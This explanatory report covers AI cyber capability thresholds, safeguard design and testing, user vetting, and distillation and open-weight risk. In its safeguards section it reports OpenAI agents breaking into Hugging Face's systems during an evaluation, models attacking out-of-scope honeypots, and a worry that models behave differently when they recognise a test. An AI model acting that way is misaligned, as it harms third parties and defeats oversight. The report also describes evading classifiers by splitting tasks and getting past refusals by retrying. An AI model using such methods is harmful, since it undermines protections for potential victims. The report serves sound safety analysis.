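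Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

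Ten attempts are too few to tell these models apart with much confidence. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37). The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that the first version had failed, which is further evidence that it is better. This supports the Forum's point about testing close to release, because a firm that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the model.

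Meta's first outcome threshold is an automated "end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", with protections such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. The Last Ones falls short of this description because, according to AISI, its simulated networks are small and undefended and the attacker has already gained initial access. A model that completes the range therefore hasn't shown that it could get into a well-protected company.

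A model can reach OpenAI's high threshold in one of two ways. The first is by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The Last Ones can't establish this either, because it had no active defenders or defensive tools and didn't penalize the model for actions that would have triggered a security alert. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack weakly defended networks on its own, but says it can't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

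OpenAI's other alternative is automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The case is stronger here, because a model has to find and exploit flaws to complete the range. But OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether flaws in a simulation count as relevant, or how often the model must succeed. A model that succeeds three times in ten might be good enough for a criminal who can attack hundreds of small firms, but not for a spy who has one target and can't risk detection.

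Better tests would include defenders. AISI and Sperisen et al. both call for such tests, and some researchers have begun to build them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over both simulated networks when nobody opposed it. When the researchers added a defender, they gave it 30 minutes to prepare before the attack started. Tests with defenders are more expensive, and their results depend on the defender's skill, so they could be even harder to compare across firms.

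### What the firms decided

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, is an example of a firm reaching a decision without conclusive evidence. The company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It tested the first with professional-level CTF challenges, the second with its own cyber range, and the third with CVE-Bench, which contains real flaws in web applications.

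OpenAI set a pass mark for each test and treated passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for its high level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was at the high level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the corresponding safeguards. This approach fits the Forum's advice on cumulative evidence, but the advice doesn't include OpenAI's rule that uncertainty about a model that passes every test is a reason to apply safeguards.

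GPT-5.3-Codex did little or no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on at least two of the tests. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the CTF challenges and scored 90 percent against 87 percent on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so if it tested both models the same way, the gap is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the high level because the model wasn't consistent enough, and it read the new model's slightly lower error rate as a potential sign of high capability.

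OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't make this distinction when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post on X (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only the post would think OpenAI had established that the model had the capability, when OpenAI had acted because it couldn't rule the capability out.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical cyber level. The tests it had used in February could not have determined on their own whether a model had reached that level. The critical threshold concerns hardened targets, which OpenAI had said its cyber range didn't yet represent. The CTF challenges tested isolated skills, and CVE-Bench covered only web applications.

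Anthropic had no comparable decision to make about Mythos Preview because its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no cyber threshold. Google has a cyber threshold, but it is worded too generally to test directly. The Forum's appendix lists only CTF exercises for Google's 2025 safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. Unless Google also used evidence that the appendix omits, its assessment falls short of the mix of methods the Forum recommends.

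### The dispute over the trend

Meserole testified in June 2026 that the newest models' cyber abilities followed a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. His main evidence was scores on SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93 percent, which he called only slightly above the projection.

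AISI drew a different conclusion from its own cyber tests. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

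The two claims are partly about different skills. AISI also looked at METR's software engineering data and found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, so the model barely changed the trend. Meserole may therefore be right about software in general while AISI is right about hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, from the research firm Lyptus Research, that the doubling time for offensive cyber tasks has been 5.7 months since 2024. The models covered are older than Mythos Preview, so this estimate can't show whether the trend has since broken.

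AISI's evidence on cyber is better than the SWE-bench Verified scores Meserole cited. That benchmark doesn't test hacking, and OpenAI had abandoned it more than three months before he testified. Its scores also can't exceed 100 percent, so even an enormous jump in ability could have beaten the 87 percent forecast by only 13 points. Meserole also pointed to a growing number of zero-days that AI systems had found since 2024, but different teams found them in different software, so the counts don't establish a rate.

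AISI can't measure precisely how far above the trend the newest models are, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and those models solved nearly all of them. The institute also caps how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do.

If ability improves steadily, a developer can estimate when its models will reach a threshold and prepare safeguards in time. If ability can jump between one model and the next, or between two versions of the same model, the developer needs to test more often and act on results that fall well short of the threshold.

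## Choosing safeguards and testing them

Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to make misuse harder without taking the model away from defenders. The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five types: limiting what the model can do, training how it behaves, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping defenders. Developers generally layer several, a strategy called defence in depth. The Forum doesn't prescribe a combination, and it says many safeguards still need research to show that they work.

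The Forum leaves out measures that protect models from compromise, including those that prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to override its safety training. This exclusion is awkward because the Forum names jailbreaks as a weakness of two of the three training methods it lists.

### The five types

Limiting capability means removing dangerous knowledge or keeping the model from acquiring it. A developer can alter a trained model to erase a particular skill, which is called unlearning, or train the model on invented but plausible errors, which is called false learning. In principle, limiting capability is the strongest protection, since no prompt can draw out a skill the model lacks. But the Forum calls these techniques largely experimental, and developers don't widely use them against hacking. Erasing hacking skills would also deprive defenders of them.

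Behavioural training teaches the model when to withhold a skill but doesn't remove the skill. The developer first trains the model on sample answers, such as one that explains a defensive concept but declines to give step-by-step instructions for an exploit. Then people or another AI system rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Because the skill remains, a jailbreak can bring it out, and anyone able to retrain the model can undo the safety training. The model may also learn to get high ratings without giving better answers, for example by writing long ones that contain little of value.

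Detection tools screen a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to look for signs of malicious intent, but it is slow and costly at high volume. A custom-trained classifier is cheaper to run but takes longer to build. A linear probe reads the model's internal activity, so it can stop an exploit before the model finishes writing it, but developers usually have to retrain it for each new version. Attackers can evade classifiers by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts. Monitoring an account over time can reveal a task split into steps, though human review is slow and may flag honest researchers.

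The Forum's main example of access control is staged deployment. A developer first gives a model to a small, vetted group, then widens access as it learns how people use the model. Small organisations may not have the staff to pass the vetting.

Helping defenders includes sharing information about threats, building defensive tools, and giving qualified defenders access to stronger features. Legal and commercial concerns limit what firms can share, and the best tools may reach only well-resourced organisations. The Forum counts trusted-access programmes as a way of helping defenders, although they also control access.

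OpenAI combined several types of safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, the company listed safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access for advanced capabilities, and enforcement that draws on threat intelligence. It didn't list capability removal.

### Why detection is hard

An attacker and a defender may make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". No classifier can determine from that text alone whether the request is malicious. The Forum says effective screening often requires context, such as who is asking, what the target is, and whether the task is a bottleneck for attackers.

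Even when the text does give clues, most flags will be false if malicious requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, users send 1,000,000 cyber requests, of which 1,000 (0.1 percent) are malicious. A classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7 percent of its flags are correct. A developer that blocked every flagged request would block more than ten legitimate requests for each malicious one. For half the flags to be correct, the share of legitimate requests flagged would have to fall from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

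Vetting users helps with both problems. It gives the developer some of the missing context. It also lets the developer set looser rules for verified defenders than for everyone else, because attackers should be rarer in the verified group.

### Vetting in practice

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibits trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

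In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled software without the source code. By August, OpenAI had two tiers for partners, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for finding flaws and testing exploits.

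Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which it didn't release to the public. In April it gave access to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software before attackers have similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, says the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each in their own software.

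Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were high or critical, so more than a third were false or less serious than the model had rated them.

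Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks its count missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Early access for defenders reduces risk only if someone fixes the flaws they find, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

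OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra at its critical cyber level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI planned a general release but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face a broader range of refusals. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them.

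### Faked credentials and excluded defenders

The Forum warns that people change jobs, that legitimate organisations can have malicious insiders, and that attackers can fabricate credentials. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had posed as a security firm.

The firms have responded partly by tightening account security. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that OpenAI required approved users to adopt phishing-resistant logins from June 1. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, who by default can connect only from approved internet addresses, according to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

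These measures make a defender's account harder to steal, but they do little to stop an insider or an applicant who lies convincingly. OpenAI has to catch such people through their behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says the company monitors for actions outside a user's authorisation and blocks high-risk help.

The Forum also objects that vetting may shut out small organisations, which are among the most likely victims. Meserole told Congress that the danger was greatest for small, under-resourced operators in sectors such as water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may once have found them not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort needed.

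According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI says it wants to make its tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. It committed $10 million in usage credits to defenders in February and later announced a $1 billion programme that, according to Enter.co, is meant to reach defence teams with few resources, including governments. Anthropic has a verification programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals. Even with subsidised access, a small water utility needs someone who can act on what the model finds.

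Even vetted defenders may not get everything they need. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Before Astra's release, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted and sometimes stop legitimate work.

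### Testing the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of single safeguards and of the whole system. For a single classifier, a developer can measure recall (the share of malicious requests it catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). The classifier in the invented example has a recall of 95 percent and a precision of 8.7 percent, so a developer that reported only recall would make it look far better than it is.

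Testing safeguards separately can't show how well they work together. Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of malicious requests when tested alone. Used together, they would miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if both miss the same requests.

Different safeguards are likely to miss some of the same attacks. The Forum notes that a classifier can be another copy of the model it screens, and a disguise that fools one copy may well fool the other. Splitting an attack into innocent-looking steps can also defeat both refusal training and any classifier that sees one request at a time. Extra layers can also block more legitimate requests. If two layers each wrongly block 1 percent of legitimate requests and their errors are independent, together they block almost 2 percent.

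The Forum sees a role in testing for both a developer's own staff and outside security firms. The staff know how the model works but may share the organisation's blind spots. Outside firms have tested other companies' models and may recognise weaknesses that the staff miss. Testers should try requests the model ought to refuse, requests it ought to answer cautiously, and requests it ought to fulfil. They can repeat each request, combine it with jailbreaks, and spread it over a long conversation.

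The Forum says red-teamers should test the system as users will encounter it. Developers should keep monitoring their safeguards after release, because attackers find new ways around them. Useful measures include how accurately the system detects misuse and how often it blocks malicious requests.

OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the 91.5 percent figure is an average over jailbreaks that OpenAI chose, and a real attacker needs only one that works. OpenAI also attributes the gain to the model's training, so the figure doesn't show how many of these requests would get past the whole system.

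A model can also cause harm that no user intends. During a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test with "honeypots", targets outside the assigned task that a model might attack as a shortcut. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. GPT-6 Cyber left them alone in 99.93 percent of tests, even without safety instructions. But Enter.co reports that OpenAI's head of cyber preparedness, Fouad Matin, still worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

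OpenAI has also involved outsiders. Help Net Security describes lab tests with Dragos, an industrial security company, in which requests progressed from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and taking unauthorised actions on devices. Dragos' chief AI officer described how, on a mock power plant, the model found two zero-days in engineering software with almost no instructions. That finding shows the model's skill, but not how well the protections held.

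The Forum sets no pass mark for these tests. It says safeguards must reduce risk to "acceptable levels" but doesn't define them, so each firm decides for itself. In May, Anthropic said no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Both could have been right, since safeguards may have improved over the summer and OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced cyber features. But without a shared standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had better safeguards or accepted more risk.

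### Copied and open-weight models

A developer's safeguards cover only the models it controls. Someone can get around them through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief published ten days after the cyber report, warns that the new model can gain the original's skills without its safety measures. A new model with strong coding skills may have little or none of the original's safety training, and it has none of the developer's classifiers or user checks.

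People who copy a model often try to collect its reasoning, for example by asking it to solve hard problems step by step or to explain how it grades another model's answers. Ordinary users make the same requests for harmless reasons, so developers again have trouble telling the two groups apart. On April 6, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese-linked copying through the Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The firms also have a commercial reason to oppose copying. The Forum's brief doesn't measure how much hacking ability this kind of copying transfers.

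Safeguards are also easy to lose when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model privately and can often reverse its refusal training, while the developer can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

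AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. The vetting and monitoring that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex therefore limited access to this level of skill on short tasks for only about four months. The gap was longer on simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

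AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. Defenders with early access would have until about then to fix the flaws they find. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, so four months may be far too short for a maintainer with a long queue of them.
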